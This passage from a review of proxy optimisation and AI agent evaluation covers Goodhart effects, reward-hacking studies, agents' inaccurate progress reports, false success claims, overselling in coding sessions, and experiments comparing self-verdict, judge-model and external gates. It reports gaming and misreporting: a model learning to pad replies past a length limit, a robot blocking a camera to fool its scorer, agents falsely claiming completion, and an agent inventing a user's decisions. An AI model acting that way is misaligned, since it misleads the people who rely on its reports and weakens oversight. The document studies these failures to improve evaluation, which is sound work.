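When a proxy's error isn't independent of the objective, selecting on the proxy can lower the objective. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero at every level of the objective but have the longest tails for the worst candidates. Strong selection then picks those candidates, and the expected objective falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which the objective averages 1 before selection and can't go below 0, and selection drives it towards 0.

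Dependence between the objective and the proxy's error is less dangerous if the two are jointly normal. The expected objective is then a linear function of the proxy, so a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the objective never becomes harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the correlation among the selected candidates still fades to zero, an outcome they call benign. A weak correlation among a workflow's best versions is therefore poor evidence that selection has stopped working.

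The distribution of a proxy's error can matter more than the correlation people usually report. If the errors are normal, selecting with a proxy that correlates 0.9 with the objective delivers 90% of the gain that a perfect measure would, however many candidates there are. If the errors have power-law tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is to select no more narrowly than the top 49% of candidates at that correlation. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

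A simulation in the same paper shows how badly a well-correlated proxy can fail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 settings for a simple recommendation algorithm and scored each with a measure that underestimated how far users' tastes drift towards what they have already watched. The measure's correlation with the goal was 0.8, but the setting it ranked highest scored 986 on the goal, while the best available setting scored 56,539.

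*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an even smaller example. A text generator produces each of two ordinary outputs 49% of the time and a third output 2% of the time. The proxy ranks the two common outputs correctly, so its overall correlation with true acceptability is positive. But the rare output is bad and has the highest proxy score, so strong selection on the proxy makes it common.

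### Routes that bypass the objective

A proxy can also improve through a change that doesn't affect the objective. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything. In software, fixing bugs reduces exceptions, which shortens the error log. An agent told to shorten the log could fix bugs, but it could also suppress the exceptions or delete lines. Both shortcuts belong to the causal variant and leave the bugs unfixed.

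Improving a proxy can make performance on the objective worse if it uses up something the objective depends on. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding it for citations, legal jargon and length but not for correct answers. The proxy score rose from −0.5 to +1.7 during training, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% (chance level) to 7.2%.

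Most of that fall came from missing answers. The model had to end each reply with a line stating its answer, and the software cut replies off at 256 tokens, or word fragments. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, more than fit within the limit. Replies grew until they reached the limit, and the share with a readable answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer. Among the roughly 35 replies that still gave an answer, accuracy was 65.7%, up from 55.6%, but that is too few replies to establish an improvement.

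Whether this objective was flat or falling depends on how answers are scored. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a score that gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. It stayed near zero throughout training because right and wrong guesses roughly cancel and missing answers count as zero. That score therefore showed only a lack of progress, while the fall in accuracy showed that the model had almost stopped answering.

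### Agents that act on the measure

In the adversarial variant, one party sets the metric and another responds to it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example, possibly a legend, of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India. In the story, people bred cobras to collect the money, and the country ended up with more cobras than before the bounty. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the camera and the object, which fooled the model that scored it.

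The robot made no progress on its objective, and the bounty made the problem it targeted worse. Tampering with a measure doesn't by itself change what is being measured, so any harm comes from side effects or from useful work the agent neglects. The selection formulas can't be used to predict how far the proxy and the objective will diverge, because the agent now chooses the proxy's error.

This variant is hard to distinguish from the causal one in agent workflows, where the owner usually sets the metric and the agent makes the changes. Deleting lines from an error log fits both variants, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe the cobra story as a form of metric manipulation. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* treats the gap as a property of the evaluator, whatever the agent intends. This view is probably more useful to someone choosing a gate, because an honest agent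 can accidentally find the same loophole as a dishonest one.

### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse and colleagues ask what it would take for a proxy to be safe to optimise by any method. They compare *policies*, or ways of behaving, and write *J* for a policy's expected score. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

*J*proxy(π) < *J*proxy(π′) and *J*true(π) > *J*true(π′)

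In words, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the objective. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (worth 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (worth 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if every plan fixes which rooms the robot cleans, but hackable if the robot can decide at random whether to clean a room. For example, a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten averages 0.9 on the proxy and is worth 1.9 to the owner. The proxy ranks this plan below cleaning only the attic, which earns 1 on the proxy but is worth only 1.

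The definition of an unhackable proxy is demanding because a random policy's probabilities can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so two policies can be adjusted until the proxy and the objective rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all such policies are available, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the objective does, unless either the proxy or the objective gives every policy the same score. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't remove this restriction. For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, but finding one may require knowing how the objective ranks the list.

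By definition, improving an unhackable proxy can't lower the objective, but it can leave the objective unchanged for any number of cycles. For example, when the robot switches from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic, the two-room proxy rises from 0 to 1 while the owner's benefit stays at 1.

Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability also counts reversals that an optimiser might never find. They acknowledge that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and cite experiments by Pan and co-workers in which optimising a flawed proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from a proxy that correlates with the objective under some reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states that, under their definition, hacking occurs only if the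 policy that is best on the proxy does worse on the objective than the reference policy. By this standard, a workflow that loses all its gains but falls no lower than its starting point hasn't been hacked.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of how an objective changes as a proxy for it is optimised harder. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They did this with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

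They measured optimisation by *KL divergence*, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 3.6 for 100 answers and 10 for 60,000. With *d* as its square root, the gold score followed

best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

In both cases the score rises, peaks and then declines. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They attribute part of the shortfall in α to regressional effects and most of β to extremal ones, such as when a proxy keeps rewarding longer answers after length has stopped helping. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the score declined more slowly.

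These experiments used GPT-3 models and a gold model that stood in for people, but the pattern has recurred. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds that overoptimisation persists with those methods and also when a system only selects among finished answers.

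Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. With *M* now standing for the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and *K* for the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation can't raise the achievable gain, because the data contain too little information to identify better answers. The expected maximum of many normal draws, which was 2.51 for 100 candidates, also grows as the square root of a logarithm.

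A gold model with 70 billion parameters labeled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the researchers recorded the peak gold score when selecting from up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, √log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. Plain log *M* explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two formulas. Growth in proportion to *M* explained only 57.1%. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log *M* by only about 40%, so more data alone is unlikely to eliminate overoptimisation in a workflow. The experiments reweighted or selected existing answers, and Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

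### Does optimising a proxy always end in harm?

Maier and colleagues argue that strong optimisation of a proxy plausibly harms the objective by default, because better outcomes depend on narrow conditions that a real gap between proxy and intent is unlikely to meet. This isn't true in every case, since the objective can keep rising when the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also notes that the known mechanisms don't make every proxy harmful, and that more optimisation doesn't always lower the target.

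Selecting on a proxy can't push the expected objective below the unselected average if the proxy's error is independent of the objective, or if the proxy and the objective are jointly normal and positively correlated. The proofs by Aouad and colleagues rely on a third sufficient condition, that the proxy equals the expected objective given all the data used in the selection. The selected candidate's expected objective then equals its expected proxy score, however aggressive the selection. Such a proxy includes the full Bayesian correction, which discounts candidates more when there is less evidence about them. This correction requires a correct model of the errors, which few workflows have.

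An exact check of the objective also removes the problem. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) reports on tuning the software around an agent, using a simulated environment that verifies whether the agent has completed its task. No judge scored the agent's work, so the gains couldn't have come from fooling one.

When none of these conditions holds, limited optimisation may still help. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent brings about catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the objective. It also proves that for any amount of information, however small, some proxy containing that much improves on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. The law guarantees that such a proxy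 exists, but not that a particular workflow is using it.

The selection formulas treat candidates as independent random draws, and independence is the condition that agent workflows are most likely to break. An agent that reads its past scores can return to whatever raised them, including flaws in the measure. If an error in the measure was harmless across the first hundred proposals, the main thing the next hundred have in common may still be that the error raises their scores.

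Maier and colleagues have better support for their claim that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The proxy score doesn't reveal it, because that score keeps rising both before and after the objective peaks. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they scored the selected answers with the gold model at each level of optimisation.

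## How accurately agents report their own progress

Most workflows have no gold model to check against, and the easiest substitute is to ask the agent how much progress it has made. A self-report is useful only if successful and failed runs produce different reports. An agent that claims success every time is right as often as it succeeds, but its owner learns nothing from the claims. Park and Choi's agent, for example, claimed an improvement in every cycle.

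*CURA* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents that operate a computer, gives the counts needed to calculate two agents' error rates on the same 361 tasks.

| | Agent using Qwen3.7-Plus | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 80.3% | 31.3% |
| Claimed success after succeeding | 92.1% | 85.0% |
| Claimed success after failing | 90.1% | 47.6% |
| Claims of success that were true | 80.7% | 44.9% |
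| Success rate when the agent made no claim | 76.7% | 11.6% |

The stronger agent's claims of success were true 80.7% of the time, but it completed 80.3% of all its tasks, so its claims provided almost no evidence that a task had succeeded. The weaker agent's claims were wrong more often than right, but they were more informative because its tasks rarely succeeded when it made no claim. It admitted failure 142 times, while the stronger agent never did. Two agents are too few to show that capability makes reports worse, but the comparison shows why the share of true claims is a poor measure of reporting accuracy without the overall success rate.

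### Self-reports as stop signals

Agent frameworks, the software libraries that run the loop around a model, often act on these reports directly. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined how 17 widely used frameworks decide whether to continue or stop. In normal use, 13 rely on something the model generates, three rely on their own code, and one doesn't document how it decides. The researchers picked the frameworks to cover different products, so these counts aren't an estimate for the whole industry.

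Agent frameworks differ in how the model signals that it has finished. In CAMEL, it writes a fixed phrase. In Hugging Face's smolagents, it calls a special final-answer tool. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agent kits stop when the model replies without calling a tool, so a progress update or a question to the user can also end the run. OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, marks a run that ends this way as "finished", although it has a separate status for stuck agents.

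A framework can also stop a run based on its own records. LlamaIndex Workflows, for example, stops when a step in the program returns a stop event. Many frameworks also limit the number of turns, which prevents endless loops but can't show whether the task is complete.

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which a phone customer's connection had to reach at least 200 megabits per second. The model signalled that it was done when the connection measured 27.5, and the software stopped.

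### The progress-bar study

Wang and colleagues measured agents' progress reports throughout a task by adding one rule to τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The agent had to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, changed something but not finished, or task completed.

Before checking the model's tag, a program determines the correct one by replaying the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and reading the resulting state. The environment looks the same whether the agent is still gathering information or is ready to act, so the program accepts either tag until the environment first changes.

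Eleven models ran the full set of telecom tasks. Four largely ignored the rule, tagging at most 10.1% of the required messages. The other seven tagged at least 93.2%, but their accuracy depended heavily on the stage of the task, as the results for five of them show.

| Correct reports | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
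| GPT-5.6 Sol, formatting removed | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, formatting removed | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol often wrapped its replies in JSON, and GPT-6 Astra always did. The study's strict parser rejected these replies, so Astra scored 0% at every stage. A workflow with an equally strict parser would have received no usable reports from Astra, the most accurate model mid-task.

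Claude Opus 5 resembled the newer models in the table. On the 106 tasks that shared one simulated customer, it was right at 94.7% of checkpoints mid-task and 63.6% after completion. Claude Sonnet 5 resembled the older models, and its accuracy fell from 30.5% in the first fifth of the mid-task stage to 5.1% in the last.

Averaging several reports from one run would not have helped much. In 67% of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 runs with at least two mid-task checkpoints, every mid-task report was wrong.

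### Why wrong reports often understate progress

For the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong but readable mid-task tags were for a stage the agent had already left. For example, an agent might have changed a phone setting and still report that it was getting ready to act. In the other 10–18%, the agent claimed completion too soon. The models' picture of the task may lag behind events, but Wang and colleagues point out that the tags alone can't establish this.

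The errors after completion probably occur because the benchmark counts a task as complete once the environment is in the right state, whereas the newer models seem to report completion only after the customer says the problem is solved. GPT-6 Astra never reported completion at the 42 checkpoints where the work was done but the customer had not yet confirmed it, or at the 18 checkpoints after it had correctly transferred a customer to a human. It was right at 65 of the remaining 75. A keyword search identified the confirmations, so the split is approximate, but much of Astra's low score may come from this difference in what counts as "completed".

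Waiting for confirmation is sensible in customer service, but in an unattended workflow, an agent that understates its progress may keep working after the job is finished or repeat a step.

### The scripted testbed

Checkpoints in ordinary conversations don't always fall where researchers need them, so the team also built StageIF, a testbed of 12 scripted scenarios in scheduling and customer support. The model receives a fixed conversation history and writes the next turn. Each scenario has four checkpoints where the agent should report its progress and one where it should call a tool without reporting. A report counts as correct only if the model replies instead of calling a tool, includes a properly formatted tag and names the right stage.

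Six of the seven models in the main test reported their progress significantly less accurately before completion than after it, by 29.4 to 89.3 percentage points. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right 97.9% of the time when the task was finished but only 1.2% of the time when it was ready to act. GPT-5.5, the exception, was right 54.4% of the time at the end and between 34.5% and 58.2% of the time earlier.

The types of failure also differed between the benchmarks. The older models mostly gave the wrong stage in the customer-service benchmark, while most failures in StageIF were missing tags or tool calls made instead of a report. Wrong stages accounted for at most 13.6 points at any StageIF checkpoint. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.8% at StageIF's finished checkpoint, compared with 63.6% in the telecom tasks. A model's error rate in one setting is therefore a poor guide to how accurately it will report in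 another.

### What the remedies changed

StageIF tested several simple fixes. Stating the true stage in the prompt closed at most about a sixth of the gap for the six models that had a significant one, even at the upper end of the confidence intervals. Not knowing the stage therefore can't explain most of the failures. A reminder at the end of the prompt reduced missing tags from 25.4% to 16.6% at the two checkpoints where the agent could act, but agents still made tool calls instead of reporting about half the time. Extended reasoning changed four models' accuracy before completion by −12.5 to +7.5 points, compared with gaps of 52 to 88 points.

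When the researchers put a direct question about the stage to models that had left out the tag, 98.12% of 2,654 answers were correct. This was an easy test because the correct answer was always the same. Models that had wrongly reported completion repeated the error in all 820 answers to the same question.

In one experiment, the researchers removed the tool needed for the last step and told the models that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the step was still outstanding. Some models may have meant that their own part was done. If so, when a workflow divides a job among several agents, every agent could report "completed" before the job is finished.

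A last experiment let the models carry out tasks under different stopping rules, with 576 runs for each.

| What ended or continued the run | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The agent's stage tag | 40.8% |
| A reply without a tool call | 53.8% |
| The environment's state, basic prompt to continue | 40.8% |
| The environment's state, prompt also allowing default values | 81.1% |

Under the tag rule, missing tags ended 22.7% of runs and false claims of completion ended 1.6%. A strict stop signal can therefore do more harm when an agent forgets to report than when it exaggerates. Reading the environment removed both problems, but its advantage appeared only when the prompt also let agents fill in missing details with default values, as the prompts for the first two rules did. The instructions differed in other ways too, so the advantage can't be attributed entirely to the stopping rule.

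### Declaring success on failed tasks

Premature claims are more common in other settings. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied false success, in which an agent says it has completed a task but the environment shows that it hasn't. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it.

Advani's main data were 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight model families. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 were false successes, about 36% of failures and 6% of all runs. False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Advani identified false successes from the wording of the agent's last message, a method that agreed with human labels in 91.5% of 200 cases.

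Nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks were false successes, compared with 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the phone independently. This check may discourage false claims, but Advani treats that explanation as a hypothesis, and the study had only one such domain, with 15 false successes. The progress-bar figures also come from telecom, so the tendency to understate progress may not carry over to tasks where nobody else can check the result.

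On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, agents declared success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. This figure covers four older model families and only the agent designs that sometimes reported failure. Two other designs reported success whenever they finished, whatever the outcome.

Advani then asked five language models to judge from the record of a τ²-bench run whether the agent had succeeded. The judges were scored by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.64, with the agent's closing message removed. It scored 0.632 when given the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident wording as evidence of completion. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

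A simple classifier trained on word patterns reached an AUROC of about 0.83. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and its AUROC fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. The classifier could help people decide which runs to inspect, but they would still need to check the database.

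Advani also reports that judges scored no higher than 0.54 on AppWorld, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. The judges had to separate false successes from admitted failures. Neither group had completed its tasks, so even a perfect judge of completion would have scored 0.5.

Bad data can also lead agents to make false claims. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports 2,100 runs in which researchers made a tool malfunction. Depending on the model, 6–26% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. One agent received only half the rows of a table and reported their total, 32,000, as the full revenue; the correct figure was 48,750. Incomplete but plausible data like this led to a wrong answer in 38.3% of cases. When a tool returned nothing, agents were more likely to say that the data were unavailable.

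Pressure can also affect how accurately agents report their progress. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested nine models on 477 scenarios with added pressure and recorded cases where models claimed completion after failed actions or left known limitations out of their reports. The deceptive cases were concentrated in scenarios involving orders from an authority or corrupted tools and files.

### Reported and measured recovery

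For agents that collect information, progress usually means *recall*, also called the recovery rate:

recall = items found / items that exist

An agent can count the items it has found, but it usually has to estimate how many exist. *Forage V2* (Xie, 2026) describes a baseline agent that reported 100% when its actual recall was 15.9%, because it treated the items it had found as the full set. Similarly, an agent that finds 159 of 1,000 records and divides by 159 instead of 1,000 will report 100%, even if it counted the records it found correctly.

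Letting the agent write its own evaluation made the problem harder to see. In one version, the agent calculated coverage by dividing the number of items collected by either that number or the estimated total, whichever was larger. Whenever it collected more items than estimated, the formula returned 100%, which hid the error in the estimate. Xie's remedy is to have one agent collect the items and another evaluate coverage, revising its estimate of the total as it goes.

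### Overselling in real coding sessions

The results so far come from benchmarks and experiments, but *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research organisation Transluce, examined records of real programming work. It defines overselling as communication that would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly verified than the evidence in the transcript supports. The accurate account must have been available to the agent, but the agent doesn't have to intend to mislead.

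An agent can oversell its progress in three ways: by expressing certainty about something it could not verify, by leaving errors out of a summary that claims success, or by claiming work or checks that never happened. In one severe case, an agent used a faulty tool to ask a user sixteen questions and got only blank answers. It invented a choice for each question, then saved these choices as the user's decisions in a file that other agents would rely on. In a much milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it couldn't log in to see the page.

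Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a written rubric. It found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and severe overselling in 1.8%. In 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 5.7% and 0.1%. The two collections had different users, tasks and models, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

The severe rate is more dependable than the overall rate because a second model challenged every severe verdict. The overall rate, 34.7%, is the share of sessions with at least one misleading claim, not the share of claims that were misleading. A session counts even if the claim was about a side issue and the agent corrected it a few turns later.

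Transluce also found omissions harder to detect than false statements, since a judge has to search the whole transcript for something that isn't there. Agents' reports leave out a great deal. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) tested whether a model could reconstruct an agent's actions from its report alone. Across 5,289 sessions, the average F1 score, which combines the accuracy and completeness of the reconstruction, was 0.202 out of 1. The low score isn't evidence of dishonesty, since a good summary of dozens of actions would also omit most of them, but a supervisor who reads only the reports will know little about what the agents did.

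### Which errors honesty would cure

The agent repairing the three-job schedule might report that no violations remain. That report is false if two tasks still overlap on a machine, and unverified if the agent never ran a check, even if the schedule is valid. After the third repair the report is true, but the makespan is still 16, so the violation count is irrelevant to an owner who wants to finish earlier.

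Honesty would prevent a false report when the agent has the facts, as the agent with the sixteen blank answers had. It would not have helped the agent that added up half a table, unless something had alerted that agent to the missing rows. It also would not have helped Xie's agent determine how many items it had yet to find. Fixing those errors requires better data or an independent count.

An honest agent that hadn't checked its result would say so in its report. This is an improvement because the owner then knows not to rely on the result, but someone still has to check it.

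An agent can accurately report an irrelevant number. The scheduling agent could pass Transluce's rubric in every cycle, and its owner would still need to ask for the makespan.

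## Who decides that a cycle made progress

Even after an owner has asked for the right metric, each cycle needs a decision about whether the latest change improved it. That decision can come from the agent that made the change, a second model that reads the transcript and the edited files, or an external measurement of the primary objective. Using the agent's own judgment requires nothing extra. A second model adds a model call per cycle, and an external measurement needs access to the system where the result appears.

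Claude Code, a coding agent, has a command called /goal that uses a second model to check whether a condition has been met. After each turn, that model labels the condition "met", "not yet met" or "impossible" based only on the conversation, so Anthropic's documentation recommends conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate, such as a test command finishing without errors. A rise in sign-ups is harder to demonstrate through the agent's output.

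### The sign-up page experiment

In July 2026 Park and Choi compared the three gates on a task of this kind. An agent edits a small web app, with a landing page, sign-up steps and marketing copy, to get as many simulated visitors as possible to sign up. A program reads four properties of the app: whether the landing page has a clear call to action, how large the page is, how many steps there are, and how long the copy is. A weighted formula turns these into a probability of signing up, and the program counts the sign-ups, or conversions, from a group of visitors. The group and its random draws stay the same in every cycle of a run, so a worse page can't score higher by luck.

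The agent can't reach the simulator, which runs in a separate container on a separate network and can read the agent's pages but can't change them. Before every run, Park and Choi checked that the agent couldn't fetch a secret string from the simulator's side. They also searched the agent's output for the string in every cycle and never found it.

In each cycle the agent proposes a change, and the gate accepts or rejects it. An accepted change goes live, while a rejected one is undone and the agent receives the reason. A monitor records the effect on conversions in both cases.

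The conditions differed only in the gate and its feedback. Under self-verdict, a change passed if the agent had edited the files and explained why the edit should help. The judge was a stronger model than the agent. It read the agent's summary, the full files, the exact edits and its own earlier verdicts, but never the conversion count. It was instructed to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions that make a page heavier. The external gate accepted a change only if the conversion count rose, and it reported the new count to the agent.

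### What each gate let through

Each gate controlled three runs of six cycles, starting from an average of 33.3 conversions.

| | Self-verdict | Strong judge | External gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted, out of 18 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Accepted changes that brought no gain | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Unproductive changes accepted | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Real improvements refused | 0% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Average peak conversions | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
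| Average final conversions | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed that every proposal was an improvement, but under each gate 56% of them brought no improvement or did harm. The gates differed in which proposals they kept. Every unproductive change that self-verdict or the judge accepted lowered the count. Under self-verdict, the average run ended 19% below its peak.

The judge accepted some changes that reduced conversions and refused others that would have increased them. It accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits as a clean change, and conversions fell by 23. It also accepted a short line of social proof (evidence that other people use the product), and conversions fell by 10. It refused two rewrites that would have raised conversions by 15 and 16 because it suspected broken links. Its reasons were sensible by the usual standards of web design. The judge could have worked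 out the page's size and the length of its copy from the files, but not how much either affected sign-ups.

These rates mean the judge accepted four of ten bad changes and five of eight good ones. Picking nine of the 18 changes at random would do at least that well about 32% of the time. The data are compatible with both of Park and Choi's descriptions of the judge. In their results section, they write that it tended to favor good changes, and in their discussion, that its acceptances were effectively independent of a change's real effect.

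The external gate gave the agent numbers as well as verdicts, and the numbers might have helped it make better proposals. To test this, Park and Choi ran a variant that returned only "accept" or "reject". Its three runs ended at 104, 104 and 122 (average 110.0), compared with 92, 117 and 130 (average 113.0) for the full version. Most of the benefit seems to come from the gate's decisions, though three runs of each version are too few to detect a modest effect from the numbers.

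### One run, cycle by cycle

The first run under self-verdict started at 33 conversions and went as follows.

| Cycle | Change | Effect | Conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removed two sign-up steps | +14 | 47 |
| 2 | Rewrote the landing page with a clear call to action | +48 | 95 |
| 3 | Removed a verification step | +9 | 104 |
| 4 | Added social proof above the call to action | −6 | 98 |
| 5 | Put an email field on the landing page | −1 | 97 |
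| 6 | Added a testimonial with a name | −6 | 91 |

The workflow's own record shows six improvements. The starting page had obvious faults, and while the agent was fixing those, almost any reasonable edit helped. After that, its edits sounded just as reasonable, but conversions fell. An owner who compared only the first and last counts would probably be pleased that conversions had nearly tripled, and would miss the drop of 13 from the peak in cycle 3.

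The experiment grew out of a real deployment, the six-week workflow that rewarded new analysis. The workflow accepted 57 cycles of work on a consumer web service while recorded arrivals, sign-ups, payments and search indexing stayed flat or at zero. The agent noticed the stagnation, but this changed nothing because the workflow could count that observation as new analysis too.

The operators then made real-world results the criterion and handed the decision to an external verifier. If the results hadn't improved and the agent had no evidence of work that might improve them, the verifier left a rejection file that the agent had to read at the start of the next cycle. The agent then switched from writing analyses to releasing work. Because the operators changed the criterion and the verifier together, the effect of each is unknown. Park and Choi describe this change in behavior but do not report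 a rise in sign-ups, and they offer the case only as motivation.

### How far to trust the figures

The sample is very small, with three runs per gate, and covers one agent model, one judge model and one main task. Park and Choi don't claim that the order of the final counts would hold up in a larger study. The averages also obscure a wide spread, such as the external gate's 92 and 130.

Park and Choi changed their main measure after drafting the study's registration. The draft counted an accepted change as an error only if its effect was exactly zero. By that definition every gate had an error rate of zero, because the bad changes the gates accepted all did harm. The published definition also counts harmful changes. This is more sensible, and Park and Choi disclose the switch and report both versions, but the headline result depends on a definition they adopted later. They also never completed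 the step that would have frozen the registration before the runs.

The setup guaranteed the external gate's perfect score, because the gate used the same count that defined an error. For the same reason, its runs could never end below their peak. The gate would be less reliable with real visitors. If each version of a page drew new visitors and only a small fraction of them signed up, a count near 100 would vary by about 10 through chance, and the difference between two counts by about 14. A change that lowered the expected count by six would then look like a gain roughly a third of the time.

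The most serious objection is that the simulator's weights determine which edits help, so a designer who penalizes extra copy has more or less ensured that testimonials will fail. Park and Choi accept that different weights would change the size of the effect. They defend its direction by citing research on controlled online experiments, where most ideas that experts find plausible bring no gain or do harm.

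Evidence from real websites supports them on this. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, had a model look at screenshots of two versions of a page and predict which had won a real A/B test, an experiment that shows each version to a random share of visitors. Dooskin measured accuracy with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The kappa was 0.141 across 330 tests and 0.108 on the tests with a statistically significant winner, where the interval included zero. Fifteen human experts agreed with one another fairly well, at 0.53, but scored about zero against the real outcomes. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells page evaluations, so the mostly negative results run against the company's commercial interest.

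Asking the judge repeatedly did little to establish whether its verdicts were accurate. Two separate panels of votes overlapped on 31 tests, and their unanimous verdicts matched every time. Yet unanimous calls had a kappa of −0.100 in the held-out set those verdicts came from. The set contained only 33 such calls, which is too few to settle whether they have any value but enough to show that a judge can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong.

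### When the files contain the answer

Park and Choi also ran a control task in which reading the files was enough to measure success. The agent had to satisfy five requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of copy. Every gate had this list. The judge's error rate fell from 44% to zero, and the judge accepted every real improvement. Self-verdict hardly improved because it passed along the agent's claims without checking them against the list, and 50% of the changes it accepted brought no gain.

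An earlier version of the apparatus truncated the judge's input and omitted the exact edits and the judge's past verdicts. The judge's error rate on the control task was 17% in that version. Supplying the missing material removed the remaining errors, which again suggests that incomplete input caused them.

From these results, Park and Choi conclude that the gap between the gates comes from the information available to the evaluator, not from the evaluator's quality. The control supports the claim about information better than the claim about quality. It made success visible, but it also made the judge's task much easier. Once the agent had met all five requirements, the bad proposals were cosmetic edits that left the score unchanged, and the judge could spot those with little more than counting. On the main task, the judge had to predict whether a plausible edit would help or hurt. A cleaner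 control would have kept the main task and shown the judge the simulator's formula. The experiment also used only one judge model, so it doesn't measure how much a better one would help with the same files.

Distinguishing visible from hidden success is still useful in practice, and is consistent with studies of coding agents in which judges detect cheating well.

### Better models and better evidence

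Other studies have varied the judge's model and its evidence separately. On 159 of the A/B tests, Dooskin compared Gemini 3 Flash with the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their kappas were 0.214 and 0.178, close enough to count as equivalent under limits set in advance. The screenshots probably contain too little information about the winner for a stronger model to do better, at least at this level of capability.

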